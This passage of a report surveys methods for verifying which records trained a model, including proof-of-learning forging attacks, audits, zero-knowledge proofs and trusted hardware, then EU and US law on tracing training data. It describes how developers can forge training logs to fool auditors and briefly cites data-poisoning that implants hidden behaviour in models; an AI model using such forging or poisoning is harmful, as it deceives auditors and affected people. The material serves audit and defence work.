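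The method doesn't reliably stop thieves either, as Fang, Jia and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). In an earlier attack, a forger invented a series of checkpoints so close together that each was within the tolerance of the next. That attack relied on a tolerance that let the parameters differ by 10% after 100 steps, so an auditor could defeat it by checking shorter intervals. Fang and colleagues' own attacks work under a range of settings and need a fraction of the computation. In these attacks, a forger who knows how the auditor chooses which intervals to check can also steer her towards ones that will pass. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can make the check provably robust without a better theory of how training behaves.

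*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed that a public data trust use proof-of-learning to verify that a developer used only the trust's data. It warned that the trust would have to guard against fake proofs, and that rerunning every interval of the training would mean repeating all of it.

### Different data, nearly the same parameters

In 2022, Thudi and colleagues found a deeper problem, known as forging, in which a developer can reach nearly the same parameters from different data. The earlier batch of four records had gradients of 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, which average 0.1. The 0.4 came from Ruth's record. A batch without her record, with gradients of 0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0.2, has the same average and so moves the parameter by the same amount.

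A substitute batch only has to bring the parameters within the auditor's tolerance. An exact match across millions of parameters is very rare, but the developer can try many batches and keep the closest. By doing this for every batch that contained Ruth's record, the developer gets a log that omits her record and ends at nearly the same model. The developer could use the same method to add a record it never used, so nobody can prove from the parameters alone whether a record was used.

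According to *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), if an outsider's membership test suggests that a developer used a record, the developer can reply with a proof-of-learning log that does not contain that record.

An auditor can make forging harder by taking away the developer's choice of batches, or by reducing the tolerance to zero.

### Fixing the order in advance

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, take away the choice of batches. The developer has to derive its random seed from the data:

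$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_n)\,\|\,s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

The $d_i$ are the records, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a number that lets the developer make several runs on the same data. The seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the records. If the developer later claims to have used a dataset without Ruth, the seed changes, which changes the whole order, so the claimed order no longer fits the saved checkpoints.

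The auditor tests the fit by relying on the tendency of language models to remember recently used texts best. For each checkpoint $W$ and text $d$, she computes

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on validation texts} - \text{loss on } d$$

If the developer used a text, $M$ should jump at the first checkpoint after the text's turn in training. An auditor can also use the size of the jumps to put an upper bound on how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. Suppose the jump is below some low value for 10% of validation texts, which the model never trained on, and for almost no trained texts. If the developer skipped half the texts it claims to have used, the skipped texts would behave like validation texts, so 10% of them, or 5% of all the claimed texts, would fall below that value. The auditor divides 5% by 10% to get an upper bound of 50% skipped.

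These tests use about 1% of the data and add 1.3% to the computation used in the original training. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, they detected logs spliced together from two runs, invented checkpoints, and segments in which the developer had skipped 5% of the texts. They can't detect texts that the developer used but didn't declare, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test for. To detect those, she has to find a suspiciously large parameter change and rerun that segment.

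The method is no help with one person's record. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses so little computation is nearly certain to miss a difference of a few records. The method would suit a regulator who suspects that a developer trained on a whole undeclared dataset and is allowed to see the data, the code and the parameters.

### Repeating the run exactly

To reduce the tolerance to zero, the auditor must reproduce the parameters to the last digit. This is difficult because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result, and different GPUs add numbers in different orders. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

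*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the developer trains with extra digits and rounds them away after each layer. This removes most differences between GPUs, but one GPU may get 0.4999 and another 0.5001, which round to 0 and 1. The developer therefore logs the direction of rounding whenever a value falls close to the boundary, and the auditor rounds that value the same way. In the paper's experiments, the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per training step.

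Each side puts hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the roots match, the log passes. Otherwise, they work down the trees to the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge can then settle the dispute by rerunning only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one.

Srivastava and colleagues got identical parameters on three types of GPU when they trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters and when they fine-tuned a language model with 117 million. The developer's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual. Storing the rounding log is a bigger burden than the extra training time. The image classifier's log took about 96 MB per step, or roughly 7.5 TB over 100 epochs. A dishonest developer could also pick rounding directions to favour a particular outcome, though only among models that honest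 training on the same data could have produced.

Rerunning the entire training process is infeasible for the largest models. The auditor would need as much computing power as the developer, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on enforcing rules for large-scale training. But a hospital's pneumonia detector may train in an hour. A regulator with the same type of GPU and deterministic settings could repeat that run without a rounding log, so rerunning is the most practical check for many high-risk systems.

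An exact match is strong evidence that the declared records were enough to produce the model, but some data is used outside the training run. If the hospital tried ten versions and kept the one that did best on Ruth's X-ray, repeating that version's training would not reveal that her X-ray was used to choose it. It would also not reveal patients like Lena, whose record a script counted in an average and then dropped, or data used earlier to train a model that the hospital started from. The auditor has to begin with the raw files and a starting model of known origin, and ask for the rejected versions too.

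### Random checks during training

For larger models, an auditor can check only a sample of the updates. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside the training. At every update, it records hashes of the batch and a compact fingerprint of the parameters before and after. It then reruns a random 1% of the updates from the declared data and compares the results. It chooses these updates using a hash of what it has just recorded, so the developer can't know in advance which ones it will check.

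Liu and Sharma tried this on language models of up to 2.02 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Training took at most 1.19 times as long, and the developer didn't have to reveal the training method. A developer could also hide undeclared data inside the training code. Other methods don't address this loophole, but Liu and Sharma's system closes it by measuring the size of the code.

Sampling works badly for single records. If the developer secretly alters $k$ updates, the chance that a 1% check catches at least one is

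$$1 - 0.99^k$$

and the guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove is weaker still against someone who can hide a change from the fingerprint. If the hospital slipped Ruth's record into one batch in each of ten epochs, the chance would be about 10%. For 250 malicious documents, the number that was enough to implant a hidden behaviour in the poisoning experiments, it would be 92% if each went into a different update.

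The checking program also runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it. They call some of these protections "best-effort", and a well-funded developer would have a reason to break them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. For a training run, the developer commits to the data and the parameters, then proves that running the stated procedure on that data produces those parameters. The auditor doesn't need to see the data or repeat the training.

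Many of these proofs rely on a method called sumcheck. Suppose the developer has committed to the function $f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y$ and claims that its four values for $x$ and $y$ equal to 0 or 1 add up to 10. The check goes as follows:

1. The developer adds up the values over $y$ only and sends the result, $g(x) = 3 + 4x$. The auditor checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 7 = 10$.
2. The auditor picks a random number, say $x = 5$, for which $g$ gives 23.
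3. The developer sends $f(5, y) = 11 + y$. The auditor checks that the values at 0 and 1, 11 and 12, add up to 23.
4. The auditor picks another random number, say $y = 3$, which gives 14. The developer opens the commitment at that one point to show that $f(5, 3)$ is indeed 14.

A developer who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false one would almost certainly give the wrong value at the auditor's random number, and the error would surface by the last step. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. Since every entry in a matrix product is a sum, most of the work in training fits this pattern. (Real systems use whole numbers modulo a very large prime, and extra masking to keep $f$ secret.)

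An auditor can check a proof in seconds, but producing it is very slow for the developer. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving one fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. This is because GPUs are built for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proofs need 256-bit numbers, and because the proof has to account for every intermediate value as well as the parameters.

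*zkDL* (2023) could prove each update of an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters in under a second, in batches of 64 records. A hospital that trained such a network on 1,000 X-rays for ten epochs would make about 160 updates, so the proofs would take less than three minutes. Kaizen, another system, is much slower. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, put it at about 15 minutes per update for a small image classifier, and Srivastava and colleagues put it at 22 minutes. But each Kaizen proof also covers the previous one, so the auditor ends up with a single proof whose size doesn't depend on the length of the training, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents proofs of training with XGBoost, a popular software package for the boosted trees that banks use.

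Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved fine-tuning steps on models with 13 billion parameters, the largest so far. This kind of fine-tuning changes only a small set of added parameters. For one step on one record, preparing commitments took 3 to 9 minutes and the proof took another 2 to 4. At that rate, fine-tuning on 1,000 records for ten epochs would take one to three months on a single GPU. Xia and colleagues list a newer system that needs 17 to 31 seconds per step, but its developers don't report the size of the model.

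Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove how a model was trained by having the developer prove how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the final parameters before the auditor chooses test texts, then proves how well the model does on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. Committing first prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test, but the proof does not show which records were used in training.

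| Method | Largest model | Extra time or computing |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript tests (Choi and colleagues) | 124 million in the attack experiments | 1.3% of training, for the auditor |
| Exact repetition on other GPUs (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | a full rerun, and 20–40% more for the developer |
| Random checks (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | up to 19% more for the developer |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training (*zkDL*) | 10 million | up to 1 second per update |
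| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion | 5 to 13 minutes per record used |

Even a perfect proof covers only what happened after the developer committed to the data. If the faulty merge had already labelled Ruth's pneumonia "clear", the hospital could still prove that it trained correctly on the wrong label. Someone would have to compare the committed record with the original scan to find the error.

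### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't look into or alter. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which program it ran. If the hospital trained its detector this way, with the logger as part of the sealed program, nobody could switch the logging off without changing the attestation. Chen and colleagues suggest using such hardware to deal with operators who bypass FG-Trac.

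Sealed training is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, though Srivastava and colleagues note that on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, it is slower than ordinary training. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. The signing keys are a particular weakness, because an attacker who extracts the key from even one GPU can sign false attestations, and clients then lose every guarantee.

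The hospital could also train one model inside the sealed area for the auditor and another outside it for actual use. The attestation should include a hash of the final parameters, so that the auditor can check it against a hash of the model doctors use. Like a zero-knowledge proof, an attestation doesn't cover what happened to the data before the program loaded it.

### Proving that a record was not used

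The hospital can prove that it used Ruth's X-ray by producing one entry, but to prove that it didn't, it has to account for every record in the training set. A Merkle tree can prove that a record is absent if the hospital sorts the hashes before building the tree. Suppose the hashes, shortened to two digits, are 12, 27, 58 and 91, and the hash of Ruth's X-ray is 40. The hospital shows her that 27 and 58 are next to each other in the tree. Since 40 would have to lie between them, her X-ray isn't in the tree. She learns two other patients' hashes but not their records.

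This convinces her only if the tree covers the whole dataset and the hospital published the root before training. If the hospital could leave records out, a gap between 27 and 58 would not show that her record went unused. If it could publish the root afterwards, it could use forging to find a dataset without Ruth's record that leads to nearly the same model. Someone also has to check that training used the committed dataset and nothing else, by an exact rerun, a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation.

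Hashes find only exact copies. If the hospital shrinks Ruth's X-ray before training, the smaller image has a completely different hash, and her original will seem to be absent. Liu and Sharma make the search more flexible for text by hashing every run of $L$ tokens, so that a matching passage shows up wherever it occurs. For tokens $d_1$ to $d_L$, the hash is

$$d_1 a^{L-1} + d_2 a^{L-2} + \cdots + d_L \pmod p$$

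With $L = 3$, $a = 10$ and $p = 97$, the tokens 3, 1, 4 give 314, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 97. Changing the last token to 5 gives a remainder of 24, which doesn't match. With runs of 32 tokens, as in one of their code examples, a developer who changed every 32nd token of a document would leave no run intact, and the search would report that the document was never used. An innocent change, such as converting diagnosis codes to a new standard, could have the same effect.

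To find near-copies, an auditor has to compare the contents of the records, which she can do directly if she has access to the files. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that might let her do this without access. The developer commits to the dataset and parameters and proves that training on the dataset produced the parameters. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the committed data, such as the similarity between Ruth's X-ray and the closest image in the training set. Somebody would still have to decide how similar two images must be to count as near-copies, since chest X-rays of different people look much alike. The hospital should therefore tell Ruth exactly what it searched for: the original file, the shrunken version, her pseudonym, and any other identifier that a script may have given to a copy.

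## What does the law require developers to know about individual records?

A hospital can search only the records it has kept, and in the EU two laws influence what it keeps. The AI Act treats high-risk systems as products that must meet safety requirements, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data about them. *AI system development*, guidance from the French data protection regulator (CNIL), notes that both laws apply when a developer uses personal data to build a system.

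Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR requires developers to trace individual records through training. The AI Act requires them to know their datasets and to build systems that log their own operation. The GDPR entitles Ruth to ask about her record, but excuses a developer who can no longer tell which record is hers.

Ruth's hospital is in England. Data protection law there still closely resembles the GDPR, but the AI Act applies only to companies that sell into the EU or whose systems' outputs are used in the EU. This section's examples therefore move her to France, where a company has bought X-rays from her hospital, trained a pneumonia detector on them and put it on sale.

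### Which systems, and from when?

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. They will cover AI systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring and access to public benefits. They will also cover many AI systems that fall under the existing product-safety laws listed in Annex I, including the one on medical devices.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A French bank's credit model will therefore have to comply eight months before the pneumonia detector.

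Many older systems will be exempt from the new requirements. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before the date, it can keep selling that model afterwards without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A detector launched in July 2028 might never have to comply. Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, this was the deadline for older public-sector systems to comply, not a later start date for new ones.

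The Commission could still reduce the duties on medical devices, because the European Parliament and Council gave it power to limit particular requirements where a product's own safety law already protects people equally well.

### What developers must know about their datasets

The European Commission's *Article 10* (consolidated text of July 2026) requires providers to manage their training, validation and test datasets in a way that suits the system's purpose. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Providers must consider where the data came from, how they labelled, cleaned, updated and combined it, and, for personal data, why it was originally collected, which was the central issue in the Foresight dispute.

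The datasets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. One wrong label among 1,000 X-rays would not necessarily break this rule, because a provider can miss a mistake despite reasonable checks. A provider may also meet these criteria with a combination of datasets, even if none of them would meet the criteria alone.

Article 10 can still make some per-record information necessary in practice. Suppose the company bought half its X-rays from a hospital that took them for treatment, and half from a trial whose patients agreed only to research on lung disease. The original purpose differs between records, so the company needs a source label on each one to respect it. If the company discovers the faulty merge, it also can't correct the effects without knowing which rows the merge changed. But the Act lets the company decide how to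 find out.

Article 11 requires technical documentation before a system goes on sale. The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the contents, which include datasheets where relevant. These describe the training data in general terms, including its provenance, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled and cleaned. The provider also describes the main characteristics of the validation and test data, and adds test logs and signed reports. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. The Act thus makes a version of Gebru and colleagues' datasheet compulsory. Like the original, it need not show how often training used a particular record, so the two training runs described earlier, which used Ruth's X-ray 0 times and 20 times, could have identical documentation.

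Two other articles help to document where data came from and how it was handled. Article 17 requires providers to have written procedures for acquiring, labelling, filtering and retaining data. Article 25 requires providers and their suppliers of AI models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. A company that builds on someone else's pretrained network could use this agreement to ask about the network's training data. The duty doesn't cover free and open-source components, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

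The Act also sometimes requires developers to delete data. Its new Article 4a lets them use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when no other data will do. The European Parliament and Council kept the safeguards from the provision that Article 4a replaced. One of these, still visible in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, requires developers to delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. After that, an investigator can read about the bias check but cannot repeat it.

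### Does Article 12 require logs of training?

Some technical papers cite the Act's logging duties as a legal reason to trace training records. The text gives them little support. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime, to a degree that makes its functioning traceable. The logs have three purposes:

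- to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- to help the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale
- to help the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation

All three concern a system in use. Even "substantial modification" means a change made after the system is on the market. Article 12 lists in detail what to log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result, none of which is part of training.

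The rules on keeping logs point the same way. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A hospital that uses a bought detector has logs of its predictions but would not normally have any of its training. For the pneumonia detector, an entry might look like this:

```
time:       4 March 2029, 10:42
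system:     pneumonia detector, version 3.1
input:      image 88213
output:     clear (pneumonia 12%)
oversight:  radiologist overruled the system
```

A broader reading of Article 12 could rest on the word "lifetime", which could include development. CEN's draft European standard *prEN 18229-1* gives this reading some support, because its general definition of traceability includes a system's specification, development and validation. But its note on Article 12 narrows traceability to reconstructing how the system was functioning, so that an authority or provider can verify that it matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose.

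The broad reading makes most sense for systems that keep learning after sale. If the detector updates itself on a hospital's new X-rays, training becomes part of its operation, and one batch of wrongly labelled images could make it dangerous. Article 12 could then require a log of the update, but it would not clearly require an entry for each X-ray, even though such entries would be the easiest way to find the wrong labels.

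For other systems, an Article 12 log like the example entry connects a prediction to model version 3.1, while a per-record trace would connect that version to the X-rays used to train it. FG-Trac provides the trace but writes no logs when a model makes predictions. An investigator needs both to follow a bad prediction back to the training data, but the law requires only the log.

### The logging standards

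Technical standards will fill in the details. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a finished European standard and cites it in the EU's *Official Journal* if it accurately reflects the Act. A provider who follows the cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the provider meets the corresponding requirements unless someone shows otherwise.

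Two logging standards are being developed. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes how to log events in AI systems generally. The European one, prEN 18229-1, refers to the international standard and connects it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that by early June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment.

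In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the main AI Act standards so that they would be ready by the end of 2026. The measures included a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. But the catalogue entry for CEN's logging standard gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, only six months before the Annex III duties begin. The first AI Act standard to be approved, in June 2026, covers quality management, according to CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

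The drafts also focus on systems in use. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists three triggers for logging in the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970: routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The information to be logged includes error codes, failed operations and recovery steps.

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 goes further than the Act on log retention. Providers would have to assess the harm their system could cause and, if any of it is irreversible, keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. If a scanner program misses a tumour, the harm may not become apparent for years, so six months of logs would be far too little. The same reasoning applies to training logs, but the draft doesn't extend the requirement to them.

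### What an authority can see

Authorities can inspect the data as well as the documentation. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, full access to a provider's training, validation and test datasets where they need it for their work. The provider may have to give them remote access. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. Under Article 21, authorities can also request the system's automatic logs.

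An authority could therefore look for Ruth's X-ray in the company's data without relying on a membership test. It would see any duplicates and the label the company had given the image. But if the company had kept only the raw files, the authority could not tell which X-rays a filter had dropped. Article 74 gives access to what exists and doesn't require the company to reconstruct what happened.

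Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons, show that it needs the code to assess the system, and have found that tests and checks of the data and documents were insufficient. This order is awkward for anyone who wants to verify a training log by repeating the run, because they need the code from the start. It is also unclear whether "the source code of the high-risk AI system" includes the training program, since the company doesn't need that program to run the finished detector.

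Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale, and Article 19 requires them to keep logs for at least six months. Neither sets a retention period for the datasets, so a provider could delete its training data before an authority asks for it and still hold a complete description of it.

Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to the authority under Article 85. But a complaint doesn't entitle Ruth to see the datasets or the logs, and any information the authority obtains stays subject to confidentiality rules.

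### What a refused applicant can ask

Article 86 of the Act gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about her on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused borrower could use this right, but a patient could not use it over the pneumonia detector if the detector is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since Article 86 does not cover Annex I systems.

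The GDPR already gives a similar right for fully automated decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice explained its scope in February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. The court held that she was entitled to know which procedure and principles the assessment had actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a technical account of every step would be enough, because she would not find them intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how different data about her would have changed the result.

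A bank could meet this standard by telling an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her monthly income had been €300 higher. She would learn nothing about the past borrowers whose records set that threshold, even if one of those records falsely showed a default and caused her refusal, because the court required an explanation only of how the system used her own data.

Under the ruling, a company that argues an explanation would reveal trade secrets or third parties' personal data can't simply refuse to give one. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure would suit influence scores, which identify other people's records, though the court that issued the ruling did not consider them.

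### What Ruth can ask about her own record

The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data, including when it is used as training data. Under Article 15, they can ask a data controller whether it is processing data about them, for what purpose, where the data came from and who has received it, and they can get a copy. Articles 16, 17 and 21 let them ask the controller to correct the data, erase it or stop using it, though the last two rights have exceptions.

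Under Article 11, most of these rights no longer apply if the controller can show that it can't tell which data is Ruth's, unless she provides information that identifies it. The controller need not keep or collect information just to be able to identify someone. The company in the example received the X-rays with pseudonyms, and only the hospital has the list that links them to names, so the company could truthfully tell Ruth that it doesn't know which X-ray is hers.

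CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (5 January 2026) applies these rules to AI in detail. It is a regulator's interpretation of the law and doesn't bind the courts, but French developers will usually follow it.

According to this guidance, a developer doesn't usually need to know who is in its training data, so it need not keep identifiers only to answer requests. If privacy requires it to blur faces in photographs, it should not keep the originals to let people find themselves later. It may even discard the identifiers needed to act on a withdrawal of consent, provided people knew this when they consented. A developer that can't identify anyone also doesn't have to keep the training data for future requests.

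People can help the developer find their records by supplying a username, a recording or an image. The CNIL recommends that developers plan for this and tell people what to send. Ruth could get a copy of her X-ray from the hospital and send it to the company. Whether her rights then have any effect depends on how well the company searches. If it compares only hashes, it may miss a resized copy and wrongly tell her that it has nothing.

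If the company does find the X-ray, Ruth should receive the image, its label and other metadata. She would then see that the company had labelled her pneumonia "clear". The CNIL confirms that the right to correction covers wrong annotations like this one. A company that corrects or erases a record must also notify everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or disproportionately difficult. The CNIL suggests logging downloads, numbering dataset versions, and writing the duty to pass on changes into the licence.

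### From keeping every URL to documenting sources

The CNIL has softened its position on sources. An earlier version of its guidance, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), stated that developers who collect data from the web must keep the URL of each page, and that those who combine datasets must be able to tell each person where her data came from. That version appeared in July 2024, while the guidance was a draft open to comment from 10 June, according to the CNIL's summary of the responses (2025).

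The 2026 version says the GDPR doesn't require developers to keep every URL. Developers must give a person whatever information they have about the source of that person's data. When they don't need to trace each item, they can list all the sources they used. They must still document those sources well enough to respect people's rights and show that they complied with the law. For a medical imaging system built from an existing dataset, the developer must record the dataset's source and, where possible, how to contact whoever controls it.

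This change makes records harder to trace. If a company combined X-rays from 40 hospitals, it could send Ruth the names of all 40, although one label in her record would have shown which hospital supplied it. The change is easier to defend for web pages, because a list of billions of URLs would be a burden to keep and could itself identify people. But labelling each of 57 million patient histories with a one- or two-byte code for its source would take up about 100 MB at most.

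### Is Ruth still in the model?

People can also exercise their rights over a trained model, but only if the model contains personal data. Some models are anonymous, meaning that nobody is reasonably likely to extract information about individuals from them. The CNIL says that large language models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous. A few simpler types of model, such as support vector machines, store some training records among their parameters, and developers can look those records up.

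For neural networks, the regulator accepts that a developer usually can't find everything the model has memorised about a person. It calls influence functions a promising technique for tracking each record's contribution during training, and suggests they might identify the parameters that unusual records affected. This description fits TracIn, which follows the training steps, better than classical influence functions. It is also optimistic for now, because scores for single records have matched the results of retraining only weakly.

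The guidance is more cautious about membership inference, which it says can sometimes show that a model has learned something about a person. When a test finds nothing but can't rule out memorisation, the developer should tell the person that the model may have memorised her data. This is sound advice because the tests miss most of the records used in training. If the developer still has the training data and finds her record there, it should confirm that it trained the model on her data and that the model may have stored it.

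Language model developers can also search for a person's data by prompting the model. The CNIL recommends a procedure for doing this with details the person supplies, but warns that a matching answer may be a guess rather than memorised data. The answer could also come from a web search or a database attached to the model, in which case a different organisation may be responsible.

If the model does contain Ruth's data, the most effective response is to retrain it without her record. The developer has one month to respond to a request, or three if it is complex, and can handle several requests in one retraining. When retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts filters on the system's output. In one of its examples, a public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase all trace of him, and the developer may in principle refuse because of the cost. In another, an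 insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim, and the insurer must in principle offer a solution even though the customer had never objected to the use of his data.

The regulator says all of this holds only for current technology, so developers may in future have to grant requests they can refuse today.

### Does the law discourage tracing?

A developer who keeps a per-record trace takes on duties that a less careful developer avoids. Once a company can find Ruth's record, it can no longer rely on Article 11. Ruth may also be entitled to parts of the trace. In 2023, in case C-579/21, the Court of Justice ruled that a Finnish bank's customer was entitled to know when and why staff had looked at his data, information recorded in the bank's logs. A court could apply this ruling, with little change, to a log of when a company used Ruth's X-ray in training, though none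 seems to have done so.

The company could delete the link between its pseudonyms and real people as soon as possible. The CNIL would approve, provided that the company had no other need for the link. But if the company sells a medical device, it has to investigate failures, and it may need the link to check whether a wrong label caused one. Before training, it should write down why it needs to trace individual records and for how long. If the hospital kept the list of names, the company could still trace records without knowing whose they were, but Ruth would need the hospital's help to use her rights.

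Companies also worry about receiving large numbers of requests. In March 2026, the Court of Justice decided case C-526/24, in which a man had signed up for a German optician's newsletter, asked for his data 13 days later, and claimed €1,000 in compensation when the optician refused. The court held that even a first request can be excessive if the company proves that the person made it with abusive intent, for example to create grounds for a claim rather than to check how the company was using their data. A history of similar requests and claims against other companies can be part of the evidence.

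The burden of proof stays with the company, and a wrongful refusal can lead to compensation if the person suffered actual damage. A patient who asks how a company labelled her X-ray is plainly checking how it used her data, and the company cannot use the ruling to refuse her just because the search is inconvenient.

### What missing records could cost in court

Liability law gives developers a stronger reason to keep records. The new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on sale after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

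Suppose the detector marks Omar's X-ray "clear" and he suffers lasting lung damage because treatment starts too late. His case could go like this:

1. Omar presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets.
2. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the detector was defective.
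3. The court also presumes a defect if Omar shows an obvious malfunction in normal use, or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
4. If the detector was defective and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
5. If Omar still faces excessive difficulty because of the technology's complexity, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as he shows that what he needs to prove is likely.

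The company can try to rebut each presumption. Step 2 depends on what evidence the company has. A company that hid a per-record trace would be in serious legal trouble, but one that never logged its training has nothing to hand over, and the directive doesn't clearly punish it for that. According to the preamble, a court can order a defendant to compile documents from evidence it already has, but this can't produce a training history that was never recorded.

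The missing trace would make it harder for the company to defend itself later. If Omar's expert shows that the detector often misses pneumonia in patients like him, and that mislabelled training images are a likely reason, the court could presume a defect at step 5. The company would then have to prove that the labels were right or that the errors came from somewhere else. A trace would let it show which label it gave every X-ray used to train the version that read Omar's. Because it has none, it would have to rely on whatever data and code it still had.

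Step 3 makes the logging duties more important. The directive's preamble mentions products that lack the legally required means of logging their operation. A detector without an Article 12 log could therefore be presumed defective, but not before August 2028, when Article 12 starts to apply to medical devices. Missing training logs would not create this presumption, because Article 12 doesn't require them.

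The directive generally allows claims for ten years after a product goes on sale, and for 25 years when an injury is slow to appear. A company that deletes its logs after six months may therefore comply with the AI Act and still have no defence years later. A trace would also help a medical device company find and fix labelling errors before they hurt anyone. A lawyer might advise against creating one because it could prove that the company trained on the wrong labels, but that advice would be short-sighted for a medical device.

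The directive does not help a borrower who is refused a loan, because it covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability, with disclosure rules for a wider range of claims, but withdrew it in 2025. A borrower who was refused because of somebody else's false record would have to rely on national law, or on the GDPR if the lender had misused her own data.

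### Credit and medical devices in the United States

American law gives refused borrowers more precise rights than most people have over automated decisions. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, and it is not enough for the lender to say that she did not reach its minimum score. The lender must generally keep the application and related records for 25 months.

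If a lender refuses an applicant because of a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant get the report for free and dispute errors in it. The credit bureau then usually has 30 days to investigate. This process works for tracing and correcting individual records, but it covers only the applicant's own. If the lender trained its model on a stranger's false default, the stranger could correct the credit report, but these rules would not require the lender to retrain the model or tell the applicant.

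The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews how medical device manufacturers developed and tested their products. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers of AI devices describe how they collected, cleaned and labelled their data, whom the data represents, and how they kept the test data separate from the training data. The guidance is about as detailed as Annex IV. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to keep quality records for at least the device's lifetime, a period better suited to slow-developing harm than six months.

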